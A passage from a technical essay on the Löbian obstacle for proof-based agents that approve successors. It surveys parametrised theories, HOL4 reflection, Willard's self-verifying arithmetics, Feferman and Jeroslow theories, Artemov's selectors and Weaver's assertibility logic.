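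To use K, an agent needs a goal that mentions κ. Let Safe(s, k) mean "nothing bad happens during the k steps that begin with step s". An agent that acts at the start of step s does b only after proving in K that

b → Safe(s, κ).

Suppose the parent spends step 1 building a successor, which acts at the start of step 2. To build it, the parent must prove S → Safe(1, κ), where S is again "the parent builds the successor". There are two cases.

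If κ = 0, then Safe(1, κ) covers no steps and is trivially true.

If κ > 0, the parent reasons as follows:

1. If the successor does b, then □(b → Safe(2, κ)), by reading the successor's code.
2. So if the successor does b, then Safe(2, κ − 1), by the axiom.
3. If the successor does nothing, then Safe(2, κ − 1) holds as well, because doing nothing is harmless.
4. Nothing bad happens during step 1, while the parent is building.
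5. So Safe(1, κ), since step 1 and the κ − 1 steps after it make κ steps in all.

The parent loses one step when it relies on the successor's proof, but it gets this step back because the successor acts one step later. Take κ = 3. The parent must show that steps 1, 2 and 3 are safe. The successor has a proof about κ steps that begin with step 2, which for κ = 3 would be steps 2, 3 and 4. The parent may use the proof only with κ − 1 = 2, so it learns that steps 2 and 3 are safe. It has checked step 1 itself. If each agent builds another one, the same reasoning continues down the line:

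| Agent | Acts at the start of | Value of κ at which its theorem is used | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | step 1 | 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Successor | step 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| Third agent | step 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fourth agent | step 4 | 0 | none |

No agent in the line knows that κ is 3, and the same proof works if κ is 300. Since each agent's theorem holds for every value of κ, someone outside who accepts the induction above can conclude that nothing bad will ever happen. The agents cannot draw this conclusion in K, because they prove Safe(1, κ) but not "for every k, Safe(1, k)".

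The parent and successor use the same theory, so premise 2 holds and only premise 4 has changed. They no longer share one fixed goal sentence, because the successor's κ steps begin and end one step later than the parent's. The register puzzle fits if the goal becomes "no wrong pair costs $1,000 during the next κ steps". The original goal, "the registers hold two numbers with sum 8 and product 12", does not fit because it does not mention κ. It therefore does not become trivial when κ is 0, and in that case the parent would have no reason to trust the successor's proof.

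The case κ = 0 also stops an agent from procrastinating. Let the goal be "the agent or a successor presses the button within κ + 1 steps". Pressing at once achieves this for every κ. Waiting fails if κ is 0, because the goal then allows only one step. K therefore cannot prove that waiting is acceptable, so the agent has to press now.

### What an agent that uses K believes

Unlike Herreshoff's agents, an agent that reasons in K has no false belief about set theory. In fact, it has no new beliefs about ordinary arithmetic. If K proves a sentence that does not mention κ, replacing κ with 0 throughout the proof makes the added axioms trivial and leaves a proof in Peano arithmetic.

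It is harder to explain what the agent believes about κ. It is probably best to treat κ as a way of writing infinitely many arguments at once, one for each length of time. This explains why the proofs are correct, but an agent that treated κ this way would have good reason to accept "for every k, Safe(1, k)", which K does not prove. κ does not behave like the number of rewrites the agent has left, because each successor starts again with the same theory and constant, and nothing in the world counts down. The agent also cannot prove that κ is at least 1. Its designers can't add this as an axiom and let □ refer to the enlarged theory, since that theory would prove its own consistency.

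The design therefore tiles indefinitely, but it only partly meets Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other demands. Weaver's proof about general statements applies to K, as to any such theory. If K proves that it can prove A(n) for every number n, and A does not mention κ, the agent can conclude only "if κ > 0, then A(n) for every n". For safety goals this is often enough, because the agent has nothing to prove when κ is 0. The agent can act on a sentence A without seeing the proof if it knows that A is provable or if an assistant reports having proved it.

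Theorems that mention κ cause more trouble. Imagine two identical machines that act at the same time. One reports a proof that opening a valve is safe for κ steps. The other can conclude only that this is safe for κ − 1 steps, and because both are at the same step, nothing offsets the lost step. With κ = 3, it could conclude that opening the valve is safe for steps 1 and 2, but it would have to obtain the proof and check it to conclude the same for step 3. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent to treat another machine's reasoning like its own, which is possible here only if the other machine acts later.

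Depending on the details of the formal system, the gradual loss of strength that comes with changing theories can also return in some versions of the idea. This is indicated by the title of a further note by Fallenstein, "Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism", listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013).

### A version in a proof assistant

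Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a related idea in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*. They used HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), which is a program that helps people write proofs and checks them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that few people had tried to model a formal verification system within that same system, and that theory alone might be a poor guide to where the engineering difficulties lie.

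Kumar and other colleagues had already described HOL within HOL4 and proved that whatever this "inner" HOL proves is true in every model, meaning every interpretation that makes its axioms true. To turn this into a statement about the "outer" HOL, Fallenstein and Kumar needed a model in which inner sentences mean the same as their outer counterparts. They wrote about 1,800 lines of code that builds such a model for a given sentence and proves that the meanings match. The result is a theorem of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ". Much of the difficulty came from polymorphic constants, which can apply to many types of object and which the program has to interpret separately for each type the sentence uses.

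Gödel's theorem means that outer HOL needs a stronger assumption than inner HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that nobody can reach it from smaller sets by forming sets of subsets or by combining fewer sets than that size. Inner HOL cannot make the same assumption, so the theorem works only once. To repeat it, they define LCA(t), which states roughly that there are t such cardinals, one inside the other. Their second theorem is, for any system v:

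If inner HOL proves "for every t: LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)", then for every t: LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

One example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Here Safe(t, v) means that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The first version, v₀, installs an update v only if it has a proof of "for every t: LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)". Its designers check directly that v₀ is safe for 0 updates. For t + 1 updates, they assume LCA(t + 1), and by the theorem, whatever v₀ installs is then safe for t more. So v₀ satisfies the condition it imposes on its updates, and an update may use the same argument to justify its own replacement mechanism.

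The number t has the role of κ. Each update uses up one cardinal and leaves one fewer update to consider. But the outside argument needs much stronger assumptions than it did in arithmetic, where it needed only a notion of truth for sentences about numbers. To conclude that the operating system is safe for every number of updates, one must assume LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this holds in a model built from a Mahlo cardinal. Assuming that a Mahlo cardinal exists is much stronger than assuming that a single inaccessible cardinal does, though set theorists often assume it.

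A designer can avoid most of this by keeping the replacement mechanism fixed. The operating system could check that the new version contains exactly the same mechanism, or none, and require only a proof that the rest is safe. One use of the first theorem is then enough. The theorem prover Milawa allows more change. It can replace its entire proof checker, but only given a proof that the new checker accepts only what the old one could prove. Fallenstein and Kumar hoped to relax this requirement so that a new checker could prove more than the old one, as long as its theorems were true.

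The operating system was only an illustration. A reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project, which was considering a grant to MIRI, pointed out that the paper contained no worked example of a program that updates itself and apparently no proof checker that could run inside HOL. The reviewer also warned that the approach might fail at scale. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed. He said the follow-up work was slow because HOL itself needed development. He added that the aim was to encourage tools for verifying adaptive systems, not to build AI out of theorem provers.

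Another reviewer suggested adding enough soundness axioms for any finite number of successors. This is a good answer for an agent with a known limit. If it will rewrite itself at most a thousand times, it can start at level 1,000 of the finite stack of soundness schemas, without needing κ or a Mahlo cardinal. Soares replied that nobody at MIRI had such an agent ready to run. He said they were studying the obstacle because existing models of abstract reasoning could not handle self-reference, and choosing a large number would not explain why.

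Kumar's team later tried to build toy agents of this kind in Botworld, a simulated environment. Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, reports that Kumar considered proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection in HOL "a massive undertaking". The team built much of the infrastructure and learned more about what a prototype would require, but did not finish the proof. In 2026, Amin, whose interpreter requires a proof for every change to itself, still lists the proof theory of repeated reflection as an open question.

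## Formal systems that prove their own consistency

Changing the successor's theory or the goal does not change premise 1. The agents still reason in Peano arithmetic or something stronger, a program can list their axioms, and the standard formula expresses provability. Gödel's and Löb's theorems depend on all of these conditions. Logicians have found systems that drop one of them and prove, in some sense, their own consistency.

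For a Π1 goal such as "nothing bad ever happens", a parent only needs to know that its successor's theory is consistent. So if a theory could prove its own consistency and carry out the rest of the argument for such goals, the parent and successor could both use the same theory.

### Arithmetic that does not guarantee products

Peano arithmetic proves that multiplication is total, meaning that for all numbers x and y there is a number z equal to x × y. Since 1993, Dan Willard has published on weaker systems that do not prove this. His paper *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018) sorts arithmetics by how many of three operations they prove total: adding 1, addition and multiplication.

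The weaker systems can still express multiplication as a relation between three numbers, which Willard defines by division with rounding down. For example, the relation holds between 2, 6 and 12 because 12 divided by 2 is 6, while 11 divided by 2 rounds down to 5. An agent could still state the register puzzle and check the answer. For any fixed k, it could also prove that all numbers below 2ᵏ have products, but it could not prove this for all numbers at once.

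Willard (2020), in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, starts from a theory β with true axioms, such as Peano arithmetic, and builds a new system from four groups of axioms:

1. Axioms for 0, 1, addition and doubling.
2. Enough basic facts to prove every true sentence that a finite calculation can settle.
3. For each Π1 sentence φ, the axiom "if β proves φ, then φ".
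4. The axiom "no Π1 sentence and its negation both have proofs from these four groups".

The last axiom refers to a list that includes the axiom itself. Stephen Kleene had noticed that one can write such an "I am consistent" axiom for almost any theory, but adding it makes most theories inconsistent. Peano arithmetic with this axiom, for instance, proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. Willard proved that the new system stays consistent, as long as the axioms of β are true and axiom 4 refers only to a restricted kind of proof.

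So the system has what Willard calls a "built-in internal assumption about its own consistency" and does not derive its consistency from anything more basic. The evidence that the assumption is harmless comes from a theorem proved outside the system. Peano arithmetic can prove that if β is consistent, the new system is too. But when β is Peano arithmetic itself, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the new system is consistent.

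### Slow growth and long proofs

The restricted proofs are semantic tableaux. To prove φ this way, one assumes ¬φ and breaks sentences into their parts, splitting into branches where there are alternatives, until every branch contains some sentence and its negation. Tableaux prove the same theorems as ordinary proofs but can be much longer, because they lack modus ponens, the rule that derives ψ from φ and "if φ, then ψ". This rule lets ordinary proofs establish a lemma once and use it again.

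Willard explains the role of multiplication by comparing repeated doubling with repeated squaring. Starting from 2, ten doublings give 2,048, which has 12 binary digits, while ten squarings give 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 1,025. Proofs of Gödel's second theorem rely on a number that encodes a description of itself, so the number needs enough digits to record the steps that define it. Squaring provides plenty of room because each step roughly doubles the number of digits, but doubling adds only one digit per step, which is too few.

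There is little room to strengthen these systems. The most general limit comes from Pavel Pudlák, who published most of it in 1985, and Robert Solovay, who privately sent Willard a stronger version in 1994. Under this limit, a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs if it proves that every number has a next number and if its addition and multiplication obey the usual laws at least as relations. This holds even if the theory has no induction axioms. Willard, building on work by Zofia Adamowicz and Paweł Zbierski, found the corresponding limit for tableaux.

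| Operations the system proves total | Kind of proof | Can the system prove its own consistency? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary, with modus ponens | Some systems can |
| At least adding 1 | Ordinary, with modus ponens | No, given the usual laws |
| Adding 1 and addition | Tableaux | Some systems can |
| Adding 1 and addition | Tableaux with "φ or not φ" as an axiom for every φ | No, given the usual laws |
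| All three | Tableaux | Most systems cannot |

The fourth row is surprising because every sentence "φ or not φ" already has a tableau proof. Making these sentences axioms adds no theorems, but it lets proofs use lemmas again. Given proofs of φ and "if φ, then ψ", a proof of ψ can now split into a branch with φ and a branch with ¬φ. The first branch continues with the proof of "if φ, then ψ", and the second uses the proof of φ to reach a contradiction. The resulting proof is about as long as the two proofs together, just as with modus ponens. The axiom "I am consistent" now covers these shorter proofs as well, and the system becomes inconsistent. Willard found that the system stays consistent if φ must be a sentence that a finite calculation can settle, but not if φ can be any sentence of the form "for every x there is a y". For Π1 sentences, which fall between these two cases, Willard conjectured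 in 2020 that the system also stays consistent.

Whether a theory can prove its own consistency can depend on small differences between methods of proof. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) describes a set of axioms such that no consistent theory that includes them can prove its own consistency for tableau proofs. But one can add an axiom, without making the set inconsistent, which states that the enlarged set, including the new axiom, is consistent for Herbrand-style proofs. These are related to tableau proofs but are sometimes exponentially longer.

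### Trust that covers smaller and smaller numbers

Suppose the parent uses Willard's system with Peano arithmetic as β. The third group of axioms lets the parent infer that any Π1 sentence provable in Peano arithmetic is true. If the goal is a Π1 sentence, the parent can approve a successor that reasons in Peano arithmetic. That successor cannot approve another like itself, so the line of successors is short.

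A successor that uses the parent's own system is a harder case. Let the goal G again be "for every time t, the world is still intact at t", and suppose the successor has a tableau proof of G. If G fails at some t, a calculation confirms the failure and amounts to a proof of ¬G. Having proofs of both G and ¬G would contradict the fourth group of axioms, so it seems that the parent can conclude G.

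The gap is in the claim that the proof of ¬G exists. Suppose checking the world at time t takes about t steps of calculation. Written out, the check has at least t binary digits, so its code number is at least about 2ᵗ. The parent's system can prove that every number has a double, but it cannot prove that 2ᵗ exists for every t. The parent can therefore rule out a failure only at times t for which 2ᵗ exists. If the successor relies on a third agent, the parent can rule out a failure only at times t for which 2 to the power 2ᵗ exists.

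Suppose the parent has proved, by doubling a thousand times, that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ exists. It can then rely on its successor's proof for times up to about 1,000. If the successor relies on a third agent, the limit drops to about 10, and with a fourth agent to about 3. The exact loss depends on how long the check takes, but every approval reduces the range. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave this kind of reason for doubting that Willard's systems would help: each agent's trust in the next would cover ever smaller numbers.

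Willard argues that practical problems do not require short proofs that enormous numbers such as 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ exist, and that future AI systems would benefit from some knowledge of their own consistency. This is a reasonable defence of a single system that does engineering calculations, but it is less convincing for a line of successors, because repeated exponentials soon turn limits on enormous numbers into limits on small ones.

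### Feferman's list of axioms

Another approach keeps all of Peano arithmetic and changes the formula that describes its axioms. The sentence Con(T) states that no proof from the axioms of T ends in 0 = 1, so it must include a formula for "x is an axiom of T". Normally this formula follows the procedure a computer would use to recognise an axiom. In 1960 Solomon Feferman found a formula that is true of exactly the same axioms but makes the resulting consistency statement provable in Peano arithmetic.

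Put the axioms of Peano arithmetic in a fixed order. In simplified form, Feferman's formula is:

x is an axiom of Peano arithmetic, and the axioms up to and including x are consistent.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the second half never excludes anything, so the formula picks out all the usual axioms. Call the theory described in this way PA\*. Peano arithmetic proves that PA\* is consistent:

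1. Suppose some proof from the axioms of PA\* ends in a contradiction.
2. The proof uses finitely many axioms. Let x be the one that comes last in the order.
3. Since x is an axiom of PA\*, the axioms up to and including x are consistent.
4. The proof uses only those axioms, so it cannot end in a contradiction after all.

The same four steps work for any list of axioms, including one with 0 = 1 on it. If a list is inconsistent, the formula leaves out the axiom that first causes a contradiction and everything after it. The remaining axioms are consistent by definition, so the proof doesn't show whether the original list is consistent.

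Gödel's theorem still holds, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it has the same axioms as PA\*. Andrzej Mostowski showed that Peano arithmetic proves the consistency of every finite collection of its own axioms. It can therefore prove, for each axiom separately, that the axiom belongs to PA\*. Proving that all of them belong to PA\* would amount to proving Con(T) in the ordinary sense.

For an agent, the difference appears when it reads its successor's code. The successor's checker accepts an axiom because it has the right form. It cannot test whether the axioms up to that point are consistent, because that would require searching infinitely many possible proofs. So the parent can show that its successor acts on proofs in Peano arithmetic, but not that these are proofs in PA\*, and only PA\* is known to be consistent.

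The designers might also make the checker require, with each axiom, a proof in Peano arithmetic that the axioms up to that point are consistent. Such proofs always exist by Mostowski's theorem, so the requirement would only slow the successor down. But the parent would then have to conclude, for whatever axioms the successor uses, that they are consistent because Peano arithmetic proves it. That inference requires the same trust in its own theory that the parent lacked at the start.

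### Theories that withdraw their axioms

No program can check Feferman's condition directly, but a program can keep revising its answer. Such a program accepts the axioms of Peano arithmetic in order and searches for contradictions in the background. If it finds one, it withdraws the last axiom used to derive the contradiction and all later axioms. The axioms it never withdraws are those of PA\*.

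Robert Jeroslow introduced theories of this kind in 1975 and called them experimental logics. A theorem of an experimental logic is a sentence that the machine accepts at some point and keeps forever. Someone watching the machine can see which sentences it currently accepts, but not which ones it will keep. The theorems therefore need not be recursively enumerable, even though an ordinary program produces the whole sequence of revisions. Experimental logics are closer than a fixed list of axioms to how people do mathematics, since mathematicians have sometimes had to give up principles that led to contradictions.

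By Feferman's argument, the machine's permanent axioms prove that the permanent axioms are consistent. They prove even more. Basic arithmetic needs only a few axioms, and Peano arithmetic can prove that the machine will keep those. So if the permanent axioms proved a false Π1 sentence, they would also refute it by calculation, and Peano arithmetic has just proved that they are consistent. For every Π1 goal G, it follows that

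if the permanent axioms prove G, then G.

Parent and successor could use the same revisable theory, but the parent cannot show that the axioms its successor accepts when it acts are permanent. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, the successor might open a valve because of an axiom that it withdraws a minute later. Waiting until it was certain would not solve this, because the successor would then never act.

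Later theorems show that allowing revision mostly replaces the obstacle with similar ones. Jeroslow and Petr Hájek found that a form of Gödel's first theorem survives: if such a theory is consistent and its machine revises its answer about each sentence only finitely often, the theory still leaves some true Π1 sentence unproved. In 2017 Makoto Kikuchi and Taishi Kurahashi extended both of Gödel's theorems to theories that can be defined in arithmetic but that no program can list. When a program can list a theory's axioms, the theory cannot prove its own consistency. When the definition has the more complex form "there is a number such that for every number", as it does for Jeroslow's theories, a 1-consistent theory may be able to prove its own consistency but cannot prove its own 1-consistency, which goals about eventually achieving something require. With each further step in the complexity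 of the definition, the kind of soundness that the theory cannot prove becomes correspondingly stronger.

A revisable theory therefore cannot vouch even for its permanent theorems when the goal is "the agent eventually presses the button".

Schwarz's *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* also considers beliefs that no program can list. It counts a sentence as following from a person's beliefs if Peano arithmetic can derive it from finitely many of them. Two of the three derivability conditions then hold automatically. The third holds if the person has positive introspection, meaning that whenever they believe A, they also believe that they believe A. Löb's theorem then applies again, so no consistent set of beliefs of this kind implies its own consistency. Peano arithmetic can prove that Jeroslow-style permanent axioms are consistent because the third condition fails for them. It cannot prove in general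 that when the machine keeps an axiom forever, the permanent axioms prove that the axiom is permanent.

A commenter objected that someone could believe the plain claim "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" without believing the long coded sentence that expresses it in arithmetic. Schwarz accepted that this left a gap. The gap matters less for a proof-based agent because its action rule takes only formal sentences as input.

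### Consistency one case at a time

Artemov drops the assumption that consistency has to be a single sentence, while keeping the arithmetic and the axioms unchanged. The argument goes back to *The Provability of Consistency* (2019). Let C(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Peano arithmetic proves C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, but not Con(T), which states that C(x) holds for every x.

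Artemov (2025) argues in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* that the series, not Con(T), expresses what people mean by consistency. Con(T) is stronger because, in some structures that satisfy the axioms, it also covers extra elements that do not code real proofs. Adding the whole series to Peano arithmetic gives no new theorems, while adding Con(T) does. On this view, the unprovability of Con(T) does not show that consistency is unprovable, because Con(T) is a stronger claim than consistency.

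Proving each case separately is not enough to prove the whole series, because one must also prove that every case has a proof. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, therefore asks for a *selector*, a procedure that constructs a proof of C(n) from n, and a *verifier*, a single finite proof in Peano arithmetic that the selector works for every n. Mathematicians often prove things this way. For example, complete induction has one instance for each formula, and the usual textbook proof gives a method that works for any formula.

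The selector for consistency takes a formal proof D and does the following:

1. It finds a number n that limits how complex the formulas in D are.
2. It writes a formula that defines truth for all sentences up to complexity n. (Tarski's theorem rules out a definition for all sentences at once, but not one with a limit.)
3. It goes through D and proves in Peano arithmetic that each line is true in this sense.
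4. It proves that 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, so 0 = 1 is not a line of D.

More complex proofs need a higher limit n, and a higher limit needs more of the induction axioms, so no finite part of Peano arithmetic is enough for every case. *Properties of Selector Proofs* shows that this is unavoidable. If some finite part were enough, Peano arithmetic could combine the cases and prove the single sentence Con(T), which Gödel's theorem rules out.

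### How much reassurance the cases give

A much simpler selector shows the weak point. Given n, it checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If n does not, the calculation itself proves C(n). If n does, Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and the selector derives C(n) from the contradiction. Peano arithmetic can verify that this selector always produces a proof of C(n), but the selector would do so even if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent.

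Artemov describes this example and rejects selectors of its kind. In his view, a proof of consistency must begin with a sound informal argument, and the formal version only confirms that the argument used no outside assumptions. He adds that Gödel's theorem needs a similar informal judgement that Con(T) expresses consistency and Rosser's version does not. This is a fair reply as an account of mathematical practice, but an agent that believes only theorems cannot use the informal argument. Both selectors give the agent a proof that every C(n) has a proof, but it cannot conclude from either that every C(n) is true.

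A result that *Properties of Selector Proofs* credits to Aleksandar Ignjatović measures how little this requires. A theory T can prove the consistency of a theory W case by case exactly when T proves

if T is consistent, then W is consistent.

When W is T itself, this is trivial. When W is T with the added axiom Con(T), it is unprovable, so T cannot prove the consistency of the stronger theory even case by case. Adding another layer, in which one selector proves the success of another, does not help. The method does extend to some theorems that Peano arithmetic cannot prove as single sentences, including Goodstein's theorem. Willard, comparing this approach with his own, calls it very useful but "not a panacea", because it replaces the single theorem Hilbert wanted with an infinite collection of theorems.

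According to Artemov, Grobner (2026) extends the method to set theory in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*. In his November 2026 survey, Artemov concludes that no logical barrier prevents AI systems from verifying their own reasoning. This is right for proofs that a system has already produced, since it can check each one. Approving a successor is different because the successor's proofs do not exist yet.

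The parent can get surprisingly close. It can prove that, for every number p, its theory T proves this sentence:

if the successor acts on the proof with code p, the result is OK.

The action rule requires a proof of one sentence that covers every p, and the parent cannot combine the cases into one proof. Designers could change the rule so that a verified series is enough to permit action. That would drop premise 3 and keep premise 1, much like the rule that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered for internal changes, which requires only that later actions have proofs. Weaver's system, which affirms its own soundness in another sense, also changes what an agent may act on.

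### Knowing without knowing that one knows

The remaining option is to weaken a derivability condition directly. Ahrenbach does this for logics in which □ stands for knowledge or belief. The standard logic of knowledge conflicts with Löb's theorem because it includes "whatever the agent knows is true". Ahrenbach shows that the standard logic of belief, KD45, also conflicts with the theorem, even though it allows false beliefs. Its axioms state that the agent never believes a contradiction, and the agent believes the axioms. It therefore believes "if I believe a contradiction, then the contradiction is true", because it believes the first half is false. By Löb's theorem, it then believes the contradiction.

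Ahrenbach traces the problem to positive introspection, the counterpart of "provable implies provably provable", and proposes two logics without it. In both, knowledge is true and implies belief, and beliefs are never contradictory. The first logic adds *reasonable belief*, the condition that an agent who believes φ does not believe that it doesn't know φ. The second adds a weaker condition, that an agent who believes φ does not *know* that it doesn't know φ. Requiring instead that an agent who believes φ also believe that it knows φ would restore positive introspection and Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem does not follow from the axioms by giving small models in which they hold and the theorem fails.

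Avoiding Löb's theorem is not enough to make these logics safe for an agent that can form self-referring sentences. Schwarz discusses the Knower paradox, which does not need positive introspection. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know G". Ahrenbach's axioms then lead to a contradiction:

1. If the agent knows G, then G is true, so the agent does not know G.
2. Therefore the agent does not know G.
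3. That is what G states, so G is a theorem.
4. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows G, which contradicts line 2.

Both of Ahrenbach's logics keep the two principles this argument uses, that knowledge is true and that the agent knows all theorems. They are consistent as long as the language has no sentence like G, but Ahrenbach criticizes the standard logics because a human-like agent can form such sentences. The part of each logic that concerns only belief avoids the paradox, because no axiom states that beliefs are true.

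Ahrenbach does not work out how such an agent would judge a successor. To supply the missing line of its derivation with the truth axiom for knowledge (if the successor knows that b is OK, then b is OK), the parent would first have to show that the successor acts only on what it knows. The successor's code can require evidence or a proof, but knowledge also requires that the conclusion be true, which is what the parent was trying to establish. If the parent can show only that the successor *believes* b is OK, neither logic lets it conclude that b is OK.

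## Acting on what is assertible instead of what is proved true

The parent in the register puzzle can show that T proves "b is OK" for whatever action b its successor takes, which is almost what premise 3 requires. A designer could keep T and the reliance on formal proof, but require the agent to prove only that an action meets a condition a little weaker than OK.

### Two rules that do not work

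Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered two such rules and rejected both. One rule refers to its own provability. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence Q for which T proves

Q ↔ (OK or □Q).

Let Q be the statement that the outcome is OK or T proves Q. Suppose an agent may do b once it has proved b → Q. The parent knows that its successor has a proof of b → Q. If a calculation can confirm that the successor did b, then T also proves b, and therefore proves Q. This makes the second half of Q true, so Q is true, which is what the parent needs to show.

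But the rule also permits every other action. □Q is one of the two alternatives in Q, so T proves □Q → Q whatever OK means. By Löb's theorem, T then proves Q. Every action therefore passes the test, including writing 1 and 1, which loses $1,000.

The other rule accepts "T proves OK", "T proves that T proves OK", and so on to any depth. Let □ mean "T proves", let □ⁿ be n boxes in a row, and let X be the sentence "for some n, □ⁿOK". An agent may do b after proving b → X. If the successor's proof established □□OK, the parent could conclude □□□OK, which the rule also accepts.

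But the successor's proof need not specify a particular n. The parent knows only □X, where X is the statement that some suitable n exists, and T can prove X without proving that any particular number is suitable. To get from □X to X, the parent needs another instance of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T proves that instance only if it proves X. If T could prove X for every possible outcome, it would prove "for some n, □ⁿ(0 = 1)", which is false if T is sound.

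### Four puzzles and a spaceship

Weaver looked for a substitute for "provable" that behaves better. In MIRI's *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, an interview, the example is someone who may build a spaceship only after establishing A, "the ship will not blow up". There are four ways to get stuck:

- *Naturalistic trust*: a program reports that it has proved A, but the builder still has to check the proof.
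- *Reflective trust*: the builder has shown that a proof of A exists, but the proof is too long to write out.
- *Reflectively coherent trust*: A has the form "for every n, A(n)", perhaps with one case for each second of the flight. The builder has proved that every case has a proof, but cannot prove A.
- *Disjunctive trust*: the builder has proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the ship is safe, and that if it is false, there is a proof that the ship is safe. Nobody knew at the time which was the case, so the builder knew "A or □A" without knowing either half.

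Letting □A license whatever A licenses, as Weaver suggested for the assistant's reports, handles only the first two. Adding a truth predicate to T does not help much. A predicate that applied to all sentences, including those that mention truth, would make T inconsistent. A more limited one would cover proofs in the original theory but not proofs that use the predicate itself, so the builder could face the same obstacle with those proofs.

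### What "assertible" means

Weaver uses a notion from philosophy. A sentence is *assertible* if it has a warrant, meaning a perfect rational justification for asserting it. In mathematics a warrant is a proof in the everyday sense, an argument that really establishes its conclusion, whether or not it fits the rules of some particular formal system. This may sound too vague for an agent that works only with formal sentences, and Weaver's answer is to give axioms for it. Write W(A) for "A is assertible". (Weaver writes this with a box, but □ here continues to stand for formal provability.) For all sentences A and B:

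1. W(A or B) ↔ (W(A) or W(B))
2. W(A and B) ↔ (W(A) and W(B))
3. If W(A(n)) for some n, then W(for some n, A(n))
4. W(for every n, A(n)) ↔ for every n, W(A(n))
5. W(A → B) → (W(A) → W(B))
6. A → W(A), which Weaver calls *capture*

Axiom 4 says that if every case of a general statement has a warrant, so does the statement itself. This is the main difference from formal provability. Weaver defends capture by stipulating that anyone who has a proof can recognize it as one, so a proof of A can serve as a proof that A is assertible.

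The list leaves out *release*, W(A) → A, which Weaver regards as circular. A perfect justification should not lead to a falsehood, but assuming release means trusting all proofs at once, including any that use release. The logic is also *intuitionistic*, meaning it does not assume "A or not A" for every sentence. Weaver keeps this law for ordinary arithmetic but not for sentences that contain W, because one informal proof's validity may depend on that of another, whose validity depends on the first.

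A version of the liar paradox shows why both omissions matter. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible".

1. Suppose L. Then L is not assertible, but by capture it is. This is a contradiction, so not L.
2. By capture, W(not L).

Release would lead to a contradiction. Since L is false, release implies that L is not assertible, which is what L states, so L would also be true. Excluded middle would make 0 = 1 assertible. If L is assertible, then so is "L and not L", and therefore so is 0 = 1. If L is not assertible, then L is true, which contradicts line 1, and anything follows. Without release and excluded middle, the argument stops at line 2, with the harmless conclusion that *if* L is assertible, so is 0 = 1.

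### A system that proves its own theorems assertible

Take a theory T in the language of arithmetic that extends Peano arithmetic. Weaver builds a larger system, T⁺, from four groups of axioms:

1. The axioms of T.
2. Intuitionistic logic and induction, for all sentences of the enlarged language.
3. The six axioms for W.
4. A "jump" axiom: every axiom in the first three groups is assertible.

From here on, let □ mean "T⁺ proves". Weaver's first theorem is that T⁺ proves the single sentence

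for every sentence A: □A → W(A).

The proof shows by induction that every line of every derivation in T⁺ is assertible. Axioms from the first three groups are assertible by the jump axiom, and the jump axiom is assertible by capture. Every other line follows by modus ponens from two earlier lines, and by axiom 5 it is assertible if they are. Axiom 4 handles statements about every n.

T⁺ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. The argument Weaver used against the demand for coherent general belief shows that, for every number g, T⁺ proves that g does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Each of these statements is therefore assertible, and axiom 4 combines them into W(Con(T⁺)).

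Neither result conflicts with Löb's theorem, which restricts proofs of □A → A. T⁺ proves □A → W(A), but it can't go on to derive A without release, the principle that W(A) → A. If release were an axiom, T⁺ would prove □A → A for every A and be inconsistent. Willard's systems give up some of the strength of arithmetic, and Artemov's selectors give up the single sentence that expresses consistency. Weaver keeps both, but T⁺ proves only that the consistency sentence is assertible, not that it is true.

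How reassuring this is depends on whether falsehoods can be assertible. T⁺ cannot settle the question. If T is consistent, T⁺ cannot prove even that 0 = 1 is not assertible, because a structure that satisfies the axioms of T also satisfies those of T⁺ when *every* sentence counts as assertible. The reassurance comes from Weaver's second theorem, which has to be proved outside T⁺. If T is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, then T⁺ does not prove A, W(A), W(W(A)) or any sentence formed by applying W more times.

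To prove this, Weaver sorts false sentences into stages. Stage 0 counts every false sentence of arithmetic, such as 1 + 1 = 8, as false, but no sentence of the form W(A). Stage 1 adds W(1 + 1 = 8), stage 2 adds W(W(1 + 1 = 8)), and so on. No axiom of T⁺ ever counts as false, and neither does anything derived from the axioms by modus ponens. Capture passes this test because A always counts as false before W(A) does. Release fails it because, at stage 0, "if 1 + 1 = 8 is assertible, then 1 + 1 = 8" has a conclusion that counts as false and a condition that does not yet.

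### A licence for assertible sentences

The agent now reasons in T⁺ and also follows what Weaver calls the box rule, under which W(A) licenses any action that A licenses. These two changes solve all four puzzles.

| Puzzle | What the agent has proved | Why it may act |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic and reflective trust | □A | Every theorem is assertible, so W(A) |
| Reflectively coherent trust | For every n, □A(n) | For every n, W(A(n)), so by axiom 4, W(for every n, A(n)) |
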